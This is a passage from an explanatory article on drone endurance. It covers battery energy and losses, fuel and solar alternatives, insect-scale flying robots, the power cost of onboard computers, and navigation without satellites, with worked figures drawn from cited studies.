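The old packs stored 314 watt-hours and weighed 2.1 kilograms. The new one stored 474 watt-hours, but Sion Power has given two weights for it. A June press release listed 1.3 kilograms, or 364 watt-hours per kilogram (Sion Power, 2026), while the product page now lists 1.5 kilograms and 314 watt-hours per kilogram. The pack's energy corresponds to six cells, which would weigh 0.97 kilograms, so casing, wiring and other parts make up between a quarter and a third of the pack's weight.

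The flight times are plausible. According to the hover equation, 51 per cent more energy and 0.6 kilograms less weight would produce the reported gain if the drone weighed about 5 kilograms, which is plausible. The gain should have been smaller with the payload on board, because the weight saved was a smaller share of the total. It was larger, perhaps because the old packs performed poorly at the higher current.

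The doubling depends heavily on the choice of comparison, though. At 151 watt-hours per kilogram, the old packs held about half as much energy per kilogram as the battery of a Mavic 4 Pro. The Strike pack holds only 9 to 27 per cent more than that consumer battery, depending on which weight is right. The Strike pack can also deliver much more power, which an attack drone needs but a camera drone mostly doesn't.

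### Why some of the energy never reaches the motors

Makers usually measure rated energy at room temperature and a modest rate of discharge. A drone in flight gets less.

Every cell has some internal resistance, *R*. A current *I* makes the cell's voltage sag by *IR* and produces *I*²*R* of heat, so doubling the current doubles the sag and quadruples the heat. KiwiQuads lists an internal resistance of 13.5 thousandths of an ohm for the Molicel cell. Its voltage therefore sags by 0.07 volts (2 per cent) at 5 amps (1C), 0.4 volts (11 per cent) at 30 amps and 0.8 volts at the maximum of 60 amps. At that maximum, the 70-gram cell produces about 49 watts of heat, which explains the temperature limit.

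Sag also cuts flights short. A drone has to land when its battery falls to a minimum voltage, and under a heavy current it reaches that voltage with charge left. Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza discharged ten lithium-polymer batteries at rates between 5C and 70C and fitted a formula to the results, which gives a loss of about 8 per cent of the battery's capacity at 6C and 23 per cent at 13.5C. Below the rates they tested, the formula gives 5 per cent at 4C and 2 per cent at the lower rate of a hovering Mavic 3. An ordinary flight loses little capacity to sag, but racing or lifting a heavy load can leave a fifth of it unused.

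Pilots also hold some energy back, commonly about a fifth, because draining a lithium battery completely damages it and leaves no margin for wind. Sales figures often leave out this reserve. According to Sion Power's product page, a drone could spend three minutes at a site 15 minutes away with the old packs and 30 minutes with the new one. Both figures are based on the drone landing with an empty pack. With a fifth in reserve, the drone could not complete the trip on the old packs and would have 18 minutes at the site with the new one. A single-use drone does not have to return or preserve its battery, so it can use more of the pack's energy.

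Cold reduces both energy and power. In slides for a NASA workshop, Amprius (2024) reported that a silicon-anode cell with 410 watt-hours per kilogram delivered about 80 per cent of its energy at −20°C. A separate Amprius product sheet lists capacity at that temperature as above 85 per cent of its 25°C value. Capacity measures only charge, and voltage also falls in the cold, so a cell loses a larger share of its energy than of its capacity. These are the manufacturer's bench measurements, and many of the cold tests in its catalogue spread the discharge over five hours, which is far less demanding on a cell than flight.

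The loss of power in the cold could stop some drones from flying. According to the same slides, the cell can supply 700 watts per kilogram at −10°C. The Mavic 4 Pro needs 383 watts per kilogram of battery to hover, so it would have some margin. An FPV drone that empties a pack of 220 watt-hours per kilogram in 15 minutes draws an average of 880 watts per kilogram, more than the cell can supply at that temperature.

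Two effects partly offset the energy a battery loses in the cold. The battery warms as it discharges, and cold air is denser, so a drone needs less power to hover. Air at −20°C is about 14 per cent denser than at 15°C, which reduces hover power by about 6 per cent. A drone whose battery delivered 80 per cent of its energy would therefore lose about 15 per cent of its hovering time.

### How fast batteries improve

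Panasonic's *NCR18650B* (2012), one of the best cylindrical cells of its time, stored about 243 watt-hours per kilogram. The best cylindrical cell in Amprius' 2026 catalogue stores 315, a gain of 30 per cent in 14 years, or just under 2 per cent a year. The catalogue also lists preliminary pouch cells at 450 watt-hours per kilogram, which would put the rate at about 4.5 per cent a year. Specific energy would double in about 37 years at the lower rate and about 16 at the higher. These estimates are rough because they compare only a few cells, in different formats.

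Announcements make battery progress look faster than it is. Sion Power planned to distribute an earlier lithium-metal cell, Licerion High Energy, more broadly in early 2022. An undated company brochure lists that cell at 490 watt-hours per kilogram, nearly the same specific energy as the newer Strike cell in 2026, though Strike can discharge at a higher rate.

Lithium-sulfur batteries, which could in theory be lighter still, have powered test flights. In September 2026, Li-S Energy (2026) announced that a drone called Pegasus had flown for nearly two hours. Its wingspan is about 5 metres (Łysoń 2026, *Pięciometrowy dron poleciał na akumulatorze, który od lat nie potrafił wyrwać się*). NextGen Defense reported that the American company Lyten flew a 2.6-metre drone for more than three hours. Ordinary batteries can also keep an efficient winged aircraft up for hours if they make up enough of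 its weight, so flight times alone are weak evidence of a better battery. Neither flight shows that the chemistry can supply the power a multirotor needs.

### One quadcopter, three batteries

With a different 332-gram battery, the Mavic 4 Pro's flight time and range would change in proportion to the battery's specific energy. The figures below assume still air, a battery that can supply enough power, and a flight that drains it completely.

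| Specific energy of the pack | Energy on board | Hovering time | One-way range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 Wh/kg | 83 Wh | 39 min | 36 km |
| 287 Wh/kg (as sold) | 95 Wh | 45 min | 41 km |
| 350 Wh/kg | 116 Wh | 55 min | 50 km |
| 500 Wh/kg | 166 Wh | 78 min | 71 km |

Moving from 250 to 500 watt-hours per kilogram doubles the energy that a battery of a given weight can store. The owner could use the gain to fly longer, or keep the present 45 minutes with a 191-gram battery and carry 141 grams more payload.

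These figures must be for whole packs, and no pack on sale reaches the last row. If the Mavic's battery matched the Strike demonstration pack, the drone would hover for 49 to 57 minutes. A lighter casing could extend that time. If a pack of Strike cells kept 83 per cent of the cells' specific energy, as Dan Energy's pack appears to, the drone would hover for about 64 minutes.

### Engines, fuel cells and sunlight

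Fuel stores far more energy per kilogram than batteries, but this helps little on the smallest drones because an engine or fuel cell takes up too much of their weight. None of the alternatives to batteries is much use today on a drone lighter than about 2 kilograms.

Petrol engines are practical at lower weights on winged aircraft than on multirotors, because a winged aircraft needs only one engine and one propeller. The lightest combustion-powered type in the Dortmund survey weighs 2.5 kilograms, which is a rough lower limit. Multirotors are harder to power with petrol because a single engine turns all the rotors at the same speed, so the drone has to steer by changing the angle of their blades. Pang, Peng and colleagues built a petrol quadcopter that weighed 6.5 kilograms empty and up to 10 loaded (*Towards Long-endurance Flight*, 2017). They calculated that 2.5 litres of petrol, about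 1.9 kilograms, would keep it up for 2.8 hours at its maximum weight. The same weight of batteries at 250 watt-hours per kilogram would last about 22 minutes.

The petrol engine in Pang and colleagues' aircraft turns only about 15 per cent of the fuel's energy into useful power, and they assumed that the gears and belts would lose a fifth of that output. In theory, petrol would still easily outperform batteries, but the aircraft hovered for a few minutes and vibrated so severely that they had to slow the rotors. Their design suggests that petrol starts to make sense for multirotors at around 10 kilograms, if builders can solve the mechanical problems.

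A hybrid needs no gears between its engine and rotors, because the engine drives a generator and electric motors turn the rotors. A small battery covers bursts of power. All this equipment adds weight, so hybrids suit multirotors of roughly 10 kilograms and more, and larger cargo aircraft carry it most easily. dpa-AFX's *First Remotely-Piloted Hybrid-Electric Drone For Cargo Shipment Tested* (2026) reports that the firm Elroy and Louisiana's transport department conducted a demonstration flight of a hybrid cargo aircraft.

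Fuel cells make electricity directly from hydrogen or another fuel. Hydrogen contains 33,300 watt-hours per kilogram, but a small high-pressure tank is only about 5 per cent hydrogen by weight, and the fuel cell turns about half of the energy into electricity. That leaves about 800 watt-hours per kilogram of full tank, around three times as much as a good battery. The fuel cell, tank and valves together weigh a few kilograms, so they outperform batteries only on aircraft that weigh at least perhaps 5 to 10 kilograms.

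Tuddenham (2026), in *Drone Specs Grow Up*, notes that hydrogen prototypes have flown for several hours. Fuel cells work best under a steady load, but take-off and manoeuvring need bursts of power. The palm-sized solid-oxide type she describes runs at around 600°C and has to heat up first. Doron Myersdorf, whose company StoreDot makes batteries and so competes with fuel cells, told her that a 20-minute warm-up would make a drone useless for urgent missions.

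Solar cells yield about 200 watts per square metre in full sunshine. Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza give the Mavic 3 a surface area of 215 square centimetres, enough for about 4 watts, but it needs 98 watts to hover. A 7-kilogram winged drone with 1.5 square metres of wing and a wingspan of about 5 metres might collect 300 watts at midday and need 150 to cruise.

A solar aircraft can fly through the night only if it has very large, light wings and a battery that can store surplus energy from the day. Zephyr, which has a wingspan of 25 metres, has stayed up for more than 67 days. According to Electronic Design, the flight ended because its batteries could be recharged only a limited number of times.

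## Palm-sized and insect-sized drones

The 984-milligram vehicle in *An untethered sub-gram flapping-wing flight system* has about a thousandth of the Mavic 4 Pro's mass. By the ideal scaling law, a drone that light should hover on about 37 watts per kilogram. The vehicle draws 400 milliwatts in its lowest-power flight and 634 milliwatts when it holds a set height. That is about 400 and 640 watts per kilogram, or 11 and 17 times the ideal figure.

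Karydis and Kumar (2017), in *Energetics in robotic flight at small scales*, called the energy efficiency of flying robots a critical open question. Measurements of newer aircraft and their parts show where much of the energy goes.

### Why the smallest aircraft waste so much

For a small, slow wing, air is in effect a thicker fluid. Engineers express this with the Reynolds number, which compares the air's inertia with its viscosity:

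Reynolds number = air density × speed × chord ÷ viscosity

Pilch and colleagues calculate a Reynolds number of 31 million for an airliner and 42,000 for a wing moving at 30 metres per second with a chord (width from front to back) of 5.5 centimetres. As the Reynolds number drops between roughly those two values, the best lift-to-drag ratio of one standard wing profile falls from 164 to 34, though a profile designed for small aircraft would lose less. Whole aircraft have much lower ratios because the body and wing tips add drag. Jet airliners reach 17 to 20, but the Black Widow, a winged drone 15 centimetres across, reaches only 6. Rotor blades are also wings and lose efficiency in the same way.

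Small motors waste more power than large ones. Hawkes and Lentink (2016), in *Fruit fly scale robots can hover longer with flapping wings*, modelled how this changes with size. If every length shrinks tenfold, a motor's useful power falls about 3,200 times, but the heat from its windings falls only 100 times. They fitted a formula to data from real motors:

motor efficiency = *L*^1.7 / (*L*^1.7 + 0.001)

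*L* is the side, in metres, of a cube with the same volume as the whole aircraft. The formula gives about 65 per cent for a 16-gram aircraft, 12 per cent for a 160-milligram one and less than 1 per cent for a 1-milligram one. The last figure is an extrapolation, since nobody had measured a motor that small.

The smallest flying robots usually flap because the motors that drive spinning wings are inefficient at that size. Piezoelectric actuators, ceramic strips that bend under a voltage, are about 30 per cent efficient at any size, and their back-and-forth motion suits flapping. Hawkes and Lentink found that spinning wings need less aerodynamic power than flapping wings at every scale they considered. The motor's poor efficiency outweighs this advantage at the size of a fruit fly, but not at the size of a hummingbird.

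Piezoelectric actuators need hundreds of volts and a lithium cell supplies about four, so the vehicle needs a voltage converter. By Hawkes and Lentink's averages, the converter passes on 68 per cent of the energy it receives, the drive circuit 53 per cent and the mechanical linkage 90 per cent. After the actuator's own losses, only about a tenth of the battery's energy reaches the wings. The 984-milligram vehicle has more efficient circuitry, but it still delivers only 45 per cent of the battery's energy to the actuators.

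Tiny batteries also hold less energy for their weight. A cell's casing and terminals cannot shrink indefinitely, and halving a cell's dimensions doubles the surface to enclose for each unit of volume. The vehicle's 350-milligram cell stores 10 milliamp-hours at 3.7 volts, or 106 watt-hours per kilogram, less than half the figure for the Neo 2's battery. The cell also has to discharge within minutes, which leaves some of its energy unused. The economical flight used about 72 per cent of the cell's nominal energy. Holding height draws a higher current, and the cell runs out after about 125 seconds, having delivered only about 60 per cent of its nominal energy.

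The fat that birds burn on long flights holds 37.6 kilojoules per gram, according to *Opportunistic soaring by birds suggests new opportunities for atmospheric energy harvesting*. That is about 10,400 watt-hours per kilogram, roughly 100 times as much as the vehicle's cell.

Electronics do not shrink in proportion to the airframe either. *A 26-Gram Tailless Butterfly-Inspired Flapping-Wing Robot with Onboard Attitude Control* (2026) describes an attempt to scale down a design without changing its proportions. The designers had to change them because the servos, control board and battery came only in certain sizes. The finished robot has a wingspan of 60 centimetres, and only about 2 of its 26 grams are battery. In the 984-milligram vehicle, the circuit alone makes up 18 per cent of the mass.

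### The Black Hornet

The Black Hornet flies longer than most palm-sized drones. The 32-gram Black Hornet 3 flies for 20 to 25 minutes and takes about as long to recharge, according to the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*. A soldier carries two of them and a control station, which together weigh 1.3 kilograms, and can fly one while the other charges. The Crazyflie, a quadcopter of similar mass, flies for 10 minutes.

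Much of the difference probably comes from the single main rotor, which is 12.3 centimetres across. Momentum theory gives it an ideal hover power of 32 watts per kilogram, compared with 44 for the much larger Mavic 3. A single large rotor also has wider blades than four small ones and can use a larger, more efficient motor. Army Technology lists the Black Hornet 4 at 70 grams with a 19-centimetre rotor, which keeps its ideal hover power at about 31 watts per kilogram.

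The heavier model copes much better with wind. Defense Daily reported that it can operate in steady winds of 25 knots, compared with 10 for the Black Hornet 3, and Army Technology adds gusts of up to 30 knots. However, Teledyne FLIR gives its top ground speed as 10 metres per second, and 25 knots is 12.9 metres per second. If its top airspeed is also 10 metres per second, a 25-knot headwind would carry it backwards.

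Teledyne FLIR Defense advertises a range of more than 2 kilometres for the Black Hornet 4, as ASDNews' *Teledyne FLIR Defense Unveils New Black Hornet 4 Personal Reconnaissance System* (2023) reported. Half an hour of flight at 10 metres per second would cover 18 kilometres in still air, so the radio link probably sets the advertised range.

### Insect-sized robots and where their power comes from

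The flight time of an insect-sized robot means little unless its power source is also known. In *Acrobatics at the insect scale*, Kim, Hsiao and colleagues (2025) reported that a 750-milligram robot hovered for 1,000 seconds, nearly 17 minutes. It drew power through a wire, so the flight tested how long its wings and actuators would last. Harvard's RoboBee was also powered through a wire when its designers tested gentler landings in 2025. That same year, engineers at the University of California, Berkeley, flew a 21-milligram robot that drew power from a surrounding magnetic field and could not fly outside it.

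The 1.29-gram robot that Hsiao and colleagues flew in 2026 was an advance in sensing. Its 244-milligram electronics package measures height, tilt and sideways motion and calculates the robot's position, using 120 milliwatts. In the longest flight, an operator with a joystick steered it 1.2 metres around obstacles in 30 seconds and landed it on a sunflower. A desktop computer did the calculations for that flight. Two flights using the robot's own processor lasted 7 and 10 seconds.

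This robot's wings draw 2.04 watts through a wire. With the electronics, that comes to about 1,700 watts per kilogram. A gram of cells like the one in the 984-milligram vehicle could supply that for about three minutes if the cells weighed nothing and no energy were lost in raising the voltage. The real time would be much shorter, and such cells might not discharge fast enough.

Light and radio waves have powered other small flyers. *Habitat‐Specific Design Strategies for Untethered Soft Robots* lists a version of RoboBee that needed light about three times as intense as sunlight, a 1.8-gram vehicle that took off on radio power, and CoulombFly, a 4.21-gram rotorcraft that flew in natural sunlight. CoulombFly has to stay in the sun, but its lift of 30.7 grams per watt is equivalent to only 33 watts per kilogram, which shows that a very light aircraft with an unusual motor can come close to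 the ideal.

The 984-milligram vehicle that a team at China's National University of Defense Technology announced in October 2026 carries its own battery. Earlier battery-powered robots of about this size had stayed up for less than a second. In its four-minute flight, the new vehicle rose until the laboratory ceiling stopped it. In a separate test, it held a height of 50 centimetres by itself for over a minute. It can control only its height and cannot steer, because all four actuators share one drive signal. The robot on the wire can steer and sense its surroundings but has no battery.

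| Aircraft | Mass | Flight time | Payload | Wind rating | Power source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Hornet 4 | 70 g | over 30 min | built-in cameras | 25 knots | onboard battery |
| Black Hornet 3 | 32 g | 20 to 25 min | built-in cameras | 10 knots | onboard battery |
| Crazyflie 2.1 Brushless | 37 g | 10 min | up to 40 g | not given | onboard battery |
| Flapping robot, October 2026 | 0.98 g | 4 min, or about 2 at a set height | none reported | not given | onboard battery |
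| Flapping robot, February 2026 | 1.29 g | 30 s | 0.24 g of electronics | not given | wire |
| Flapping robot, 2025 | 0.75 g | nearly 17 min | none reported | not given | wire |
| Berkeley robot, 2025 | 0.02 g | not given | none reported | not given | magnetic field |

None of the insect-sized robots has a published wind rating. The fastest sideways speed that Hsiao and colleagues recorded was 0.68 metres per second, and a breeze just strong enough to make smoke drift can be faster. Gusts may also increase the power needed to fly. According to *Added costs of insect-scale flapping flight in unsteady airflows* (2016), small flyers have little inertia to resist changes in the wind, and researchers had barely begun to study how much extra energy they use as a result.

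### The Dortmund survey

Pilch and colleagues compiled their survey of small aircraft for a project on preventive arms control, which tries to limit weapons before armies adopt them. An average of 2.5 new types appeared each year between 2000 and 2011, and 9.9 a year from then until 2019. About 25 of the 129 types were armed, and they came from ten countries.

None of the armed types was smaller than 20 centimetres. The twelve flapping-wing types weighed between 80 milligrams and 29 grams, were all still at the research stage and flew for a few minutes at most. The three physicists suggested that armed forces might one day use such aircraft inside buildings, where there are no gusts. They also noted that engineers can cut tiny airframes from flat sheets and fold them into shape, which might allow production in very large numbers. Cheap airframes would not improve endurance, however.

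Because they thought small aircraft would stay limited, they expected competition to improve armed drones to take place mostly among larger ones. Their "small" class went up to 2 metres, and this judgement has proved poor for the larger aircraft in it. The survey left out hobby multicopters and improvised weapons, from which the FPV drones that now do so much damage in Ukraine developed. The judgement has been much more accurate for aircraft below 20 centimetres. Five years after the survey, the longest battery-powered flight by an aircraft weighing under a gram lasted four minutes. The current Black Hornet is 25.5 centimetres long and no longer fits the smallest class.

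### An energy budget for 30 grams

A 30-gram quadcopter that inspects ventilation ducts would need 7.5 watts if it drew as much power per kilogram as the Neo 2, about 250 watts. If 30 per cent of its mass were battery, as in the Neo 2, and the cell stored 150 watt-hours per kilogram, about the same as an ordinary lithium-polymer pack, its nine grams of battery would hold 1.35 watt-hours.

The flight controller and radio can be very light. Pilch and colleagues mention one autopilot that weighs 2.8 grams with its radio equipment and another that weighs 1.3 grams. The 14 grams for motors, propellers and frame is an assumption, and so is the division of the remaining weight.

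| Part | Mass | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Motors, propellers and frame | 14 g | 7.0 W |
| Battery | 9 g | supplies 1.35 Wh |
| Flight controller, basic sensors and radio | 3 g | 0.2 W |
| Camera and computer | 2.5 g | 0.3 W |
| Load, such as a small gas sensor | 1.5 g | negligible |
| Total | 30 g | 7.5 W |

The drone can fly for about 11 minutes, or a little under 9 if the pilot keeps a fifth of the battery in reserve. This is close to the Crazyflie's 10 minutes, so the assumptions seem reasonable.

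The camera, computer and gas sensor together weigh 4 grams and use 0.3 watts. Without them, the drone would need about 1.65 watts less and would fly for nearly 14 minutes. About 1.35 watts of that saving comes from the lower weight. At this size, carrying a sensor can easily take more energy than running it. One more gram of equipment would shorten the flight by about half a minute, and another half a watt of electronics by about 40 seconds.

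A drone that lands saves nearly all of this power. *Energy efficient perching and takeoff of a miniature rotorcraft* (Hsiao, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes a 32-gram aircraft that can perch on a surface and take off again. If the duct inspector could do the same without extra weight, while perched it would use only the half watt that its electronics need. If it flew for five minutes in total, it could keep its camera running for almost an hour and a half.

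## The energy cost of onboard computing, navigation and search

A drone that flies itself has to carry a computer and run it from the same battery as the motors. On most drones the computer uses only a few per cent of the energy. Autonomy uses far more energy when it makes the flight longer. A drone has to fly slowly when its position is uncertain, and it has to fly around searching when the location of something is unknown.

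### Power for the computer

Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza left the onboard computer out of their endurance estimates because it usually needs so little power. Their example, a credit-card-sized Nvidia Jetson TX2 module with its own graphics processor, uses less than 10 watts, while their research quadcopter needs 130 watts to hover. The computer therefore uses at most 7 per cent of the total power and shortens the flight by the same percentage.

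Newer modules are often more capable but also often draw more power. *Aero-VPA* (2026) tests a vision-based system for fast flight on a Jetson Orin Nano in its 15-watt mode. The Mavic 3 uses 98 watts to hover, so another 15 watts would cut its hovering time from 44 minutes to 38. The palm-sized Neo 2 uses 38 watts, and the same module would cut its hovering time from 18 minutes to 13, even if the module weighed nothing.

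*Improving Autonomous Nano-drones Performance* (Niculescu, Lamberti and colleagues, 2026) measured the power use of a 27-gram drone, the Crazyflie 2.1. The motors used 7.3 watts, and the flight controller and basic sensors used 0.28 watts. An add-on board with a camera and a GAP8 chip ran a neural network that steers the drone and estimates the chance of a collision. The board never used more than 1.64 per cent of the total power.

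GAP8's successor, GAP9, draws an average of 60 milliwatts at its highest performance setting, according to *Tiny-DroNeRF* (2026). In *Self-supervised Domain Adaptation for Visual 3D Pose Estimation of Nano-drone Racing Gates* (2026), the same chip uses less than 100 milliwatts to locate racing gates from a Crazyflie.

Low-power chips save energy mostly by doing fewer operations. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* lists the TX2 at 1,300 billion operations a second on 7.5 watts and the GAP8 at 20 billion on 0.086 watts. That is about 170 billion operations a second per watt for the TX2 and 230 billion for the GAP8, a small difference. (The review prints a figure for the TX2 that is a thousand times too low.) A nano-drone can run a small neural network that avoids walls, but the review describes detailed visual mapping as infeasible on board.

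The table compares the power that computers use with the power that different aircraft need to fly. Only the pairings for the research quadcopter and the Crazyflie come from the sources.

| Aircraft | Power to fly | Computer | Computer's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrice 200, 6.1 kg | about 870 W | Jetson AGX Xavier, 30 W | 3% |
| Research quadcopter | 130 W | Jetson TX2, under 10 W | up to 7% |
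| Mavic 3, 0.9 kg | 98 W | Jetson Orin Nano, 15 W | 13% |
| Neo 2, 0.15 kg | 38 W | Jetson Orin Nano, 15 W | 28% |
| Crazyflie 2.1, 27 g | 7.3 W | GAP8 board, 0.13 W | under 2% |
| Flapping vehicle, 0.98 g | 0.4 to 0.63 W | GAP9, 0.06 W | 9 to 13% |

A 15-watt computing module uses more than a tenth of a drone's total power if flight itself takes less than 135 watts. An efficient camera quadcopter falls below that threshold if it weighs less than about 1.1 kilograms. Designers of smaller drones have to accept a shorter flight or a much weaker computer.

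### The weight of the computer

Carrying a computer often takes more power than running it, as with a sensor on a 30-gram drone. The Jetson AGX Xavier draws up to 30 watts and weighs about 650 grams with its heat sink and casing, according to *Real Time Local Wind Inference for Robust Autonomous Navigation*, and researchers have flown such modules on drones of 5 to 10 kilograms. By the hover equation, a Matrice 200 would need about 140 more watts to carry an extra 650 grams, nearly five times the computer's maximum draw. Together, the added weight and the computer's power use would shorten a 24-minute flight to about 20 minutes.

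*Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* reports that the 4.4-gram board with the GAP8 chip cuts the Crazyflie's flight time from about 440 seconds to 340, a loss of 23 per cent. The hover equation gives a loss of 20 per cent from the board's weight alone, so weight appears to account for most of the reduction.

Custom-built research drones can have short flight times for reasons other than the energy their computers use. *Enabling Safety for Aerial Robots* (2025) describes a 0.82-kilogram quadcopter that carries a Jetson Orin NX and a depth camera and hovers for 15 minutes. The Mavic 3 is slightly heavier and hovers for almost three times as long. It would still hover for 35 minutes if it also powered a 25-watt computer, so most of the difference must come from the battery, the propellers and the weight of the equipment.

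### Finding the way without satellites

Satellite navigation needs little power and is accurate to a few metres, but jamming, walls and steep valleys can block the signal. Without the signal, a drone has to start from a known position and keep track of its own movements.

The simplest method uses only an inertial measurement unit, a chip that senses acceleration and rotation. Software adds up the accelerations to get speed and then adds up the speeds to get distance. Because it sums twice, small errors grow quickly. If the measured acceleration is wrong by a constant amount *b*, the error in position after *t* seconds is

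position error = ½ × *b* × *t*²

A constant accelerometer error of 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, puts the position estimate off by 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten. Inertial sensing alone is therefore useful to a small drone only for seconds.

**Visual-inertial odometry** adds a camera to the inertial sensor. The software picks out distinctive points in one image, such as the corners of a window, finds them in the next, and calculates how the camera moved from how the points shifted. A single camera cannot distinguish a short movement past something close from a long movement past something distant, so the inertial sensor supplies the scale. The camera corrects the inertial errors before they build up.

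Each position estimate starts from the previous one and carries a small error. *Evaluation of Monocular SLAM Systems on High-Altitude Nadir UAV Footage* (2026) explains that these errors compound. A drone can remove some of the drift by building a map as it flies and recognising places it has already visited. This works well for a drone circling a building, but it cannot help one flying in a single direction over new ground.

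**Matching the view to a stored map** can correct drift over new ground. *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* (Werner, Čapek and colleagues, 2025) describes the drone that won a German competition for autonomous flight without satellite navigation. Its lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, recorded heights within a square up to 60 metres across. The software kept only sharp height changes of more than 5 metres, mostly the edges of buildings and trees, and compared their pattern with a public height map. Similar patterns can occur in several places, so the software tracked many possible positions, moved them all according to the odometry and gradually dropped those that matched the map poorly.

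In one of the eight flights Werner and colleagues list, they deliberately gave the drone a starting position 32 metres from the true one, and it reduced the error to about 4 metres by the end. In the other seven, which covered 0.8 to 1.4 kilometres, the typical error from odometry was 8 to 53 metres, or 0.6 to 4.2 per cent of the distance flown. Map matching reduced this to between 5 and 11 metres, or 0.6 to 1.3 per cent.

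Two of the seven flights were slightly less accurate with the map, but odometry had already done well in both. For the competition flights, the team had to reconstruct the true path from camera and lidar recordings, with an uncertainty of up to 5 metres, so a difference of a metre or two means little. Map matching matters more on longer flights. Odometry that drifted by 4 per cent would put the drone 400 metres off after 10 kilometres, but map-matching error need not grow with distance if the terrain has enough landmarks.

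### Darkness, fog, water and bare ground

Both odometry and map matching need something distinctive to measure. Over open fields, the competition drone found few tall objects to match and relied mostly on odometry. Odometry also has trouble with plain surfaces. In simulator tests, Werner and colleagues found that one leading visual mapping program lost track over areas without texture and that another could not maintain good odometry above 2 metres per second.

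Flying higher brings more landmarks into view but makes it harder for the software to measure how the camera moved, because near and distant points on the ground shift by almost the same amount between images taken from a great height. *Evaluation of Monocular SLAM Systems on High-Altitude Nadir UAV Footage* adds that the terrain can be bare or repetitive.

In the dark, a camera needs longer exposures, which blur the image when the drone moves. A lidar provides its own light and works at night, but fog scatters its pulses and hides landmarks from the camera. Over open water, the waves that the camera tracks are moving, and a height map has no edges to match. The size of the error depends on the sensor and the conditions, so the percentages from the German competition, which took place over buildings, woods and fields, do not apply to a foggy night at sea.

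A drone can often navigate better by slowing down. D'Angelo, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Not Losing Your Way*, studied an inspection drone that creates its own landmarks by dropping markers or leaving marks on walls by touch. In 900 simulated runs, lower speed and active marking were each associated with fewer navigation failures. In real corridor flights, with five runs per set-up, the complete system reduced position error by about 35 per cent.

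Slow flight uses a lot of energy per kilometre because a multirotor needs nearly as much power at low speed as at cruising speed. The competition drone averaged only 1.2 to 1.7 metres per second. Werner and colleagues explain that its small local map limited its speed. Low batteries ended three of its six competition flights, and the longest of the six covered 1.4 kilometres of a 9-kilometre course. A Mavic 3 flying at 1.5 metres per second would cover about 4 kilometres on one battery charge, compared with 32 kilometres at its best speed for range.

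### Racing drones and indoor explorers

Autonomous drones can fly much faster if they know the course. In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology won a race in Abu Dhabi against other autonomous drones and then beat three human world champions. Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026), in *MonoRace*, give its top speed as 28.23 metres per second, about 100 kilometres an hour, and its best time for two laps as 16.56 seconds. (DeGeurin (2026), in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*, dates the race to November 2025, but the team's paper gives 11 and 12 April.)

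The 966-gram drone carried one camera, an inertial sensor and a Jetson Orin NX, and used no outside tracking system. One neural network found the gates in each image. Another, small enough to run on the flight controller, sent commands to the motors 500 times a second.

The team knew the positions, shape and size of the gates before the race. The drone could therefore correct its drift several times a lap by comparing where each gate appeared in the image with where it should have appeared. It could also plan its path through a gate before the gate came into view. The organisers did not allow precise measurements of the track, but the team could fly it repeatedly and adjust the software between runs.

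Speed also reduced reliability. The team's most reliable control network took about 23 seconds to fly the two laps and succeeded in 88 per cent of 43 flights. One of the faster networks took about 17 seconds and finished five of seven. The results list no finishing time for either competitor in the final against a human. In a race with four drones on the track at once, the team's drone also crashed into another team's drone because it could not detect the others.

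The drone in *On Your Own* (2025) was competitive with a champion pilot in an arena without motion tracking, though it used a stereo camera, which measures depth directly. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes another, slower Abu Dhabi entry, which reached 12 metres per second in the main time trial and about 16 on the straight.

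Brejlová's *Z tisíc týmů až mezi deset nejlepších* reports that teams in the Californian semifinal of a 2026 competition run by the American defence company Anduril did not know in advance exactly where the gates would be. All flew identical drones with one camera and no satellite navigation. The Czech team's drone found one gate, flew carefully through it and only then looked for the next. The team came ninth of fifteen and qualified for the final. A Kazakh team flew at full speed and smashed its drone on the frame of the first gate.

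Niculescu and colleagues' indoor flights show the same effect at a smaller scale. Their Crazyflie flew the length of a 110-metre corridor in all five attempts at an average of 1.72 metres per second, in four of five at 1.96, and in only one of five at 2.29. The network's training data included pictures of that corridor. For tests in places not in that data, they set the target speed at 0.5 metres per second. The drone completed all six flights along a new corridor, but only three of six when a person stood in the way, and it failed every time in a narrow cardboard tunnel with a fixed obstacle.

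With the board fitted, the Crazyflie can fly for about 340 seconds. In that time it can cover nearly 600 metres at the corridor speed but only 170 metres at the speed used in new places.

| Test | Drone and computer | Speed | Time in the air | Known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi race (Bahnam and colleagues) | 966 g, Jetson Orin NX | up to 28 m/s | about 17 s for two laps | positions, shape and size of the gates |
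| Familiar corridor (Niculescu and colleagues) | 27 g plus add-on boards, GAP8 | 1.7 m/s | 64 s | pictures of the corridor |
| New corridor (Niculescu and colleagues) | the same | 0.5 m/s target | 144 s | pictures of other places |
| German competition (Werner and colleagues) | under 25 kg, Intel NUC | 1.2 to 1.7 m/s | 8 to 17 min | height map, rough waypoint positions, appearance of the flags |

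A faster computer would not necessarily make a drone explore faster. *AgiPIX* (2026) describes an indoor inspection drone that explores by flying to the nearest boundary between mapped and unmapped space. Its navigation and mapping software used 41 per cent of the main processor and 37 per cent of the graphics processor on a Jetson Orin NX, so the drone had computing power to spare. When a learned visual navigation program controlled the drone, it reached its goal on one of the flights shown and missed it on another.

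Better software could still extend a drone's range by letting it fly closer to its most energy-efficient speed. Bahnam and colleagues point out that most fully autonomous drones fly slower than this, and they expect methods like theirs to allow longer missions. The limits from the range formula would still apply.

### Searching takes more energy than recognising

Suppose a drone is looking for a missing hiker on open ground. It flies at 12 metres per second, and its camera covers a strip 50 metres wide. The area it can search in 15 minutes is

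area = speed × width of view × time = 12 × 50 × 900 = 540,000 m², or 0.54 km²

That is a square about 735 metres on each side. This is the best case, because the calculation leaves out turns, overlapping strips, wind and the flight to the search area.

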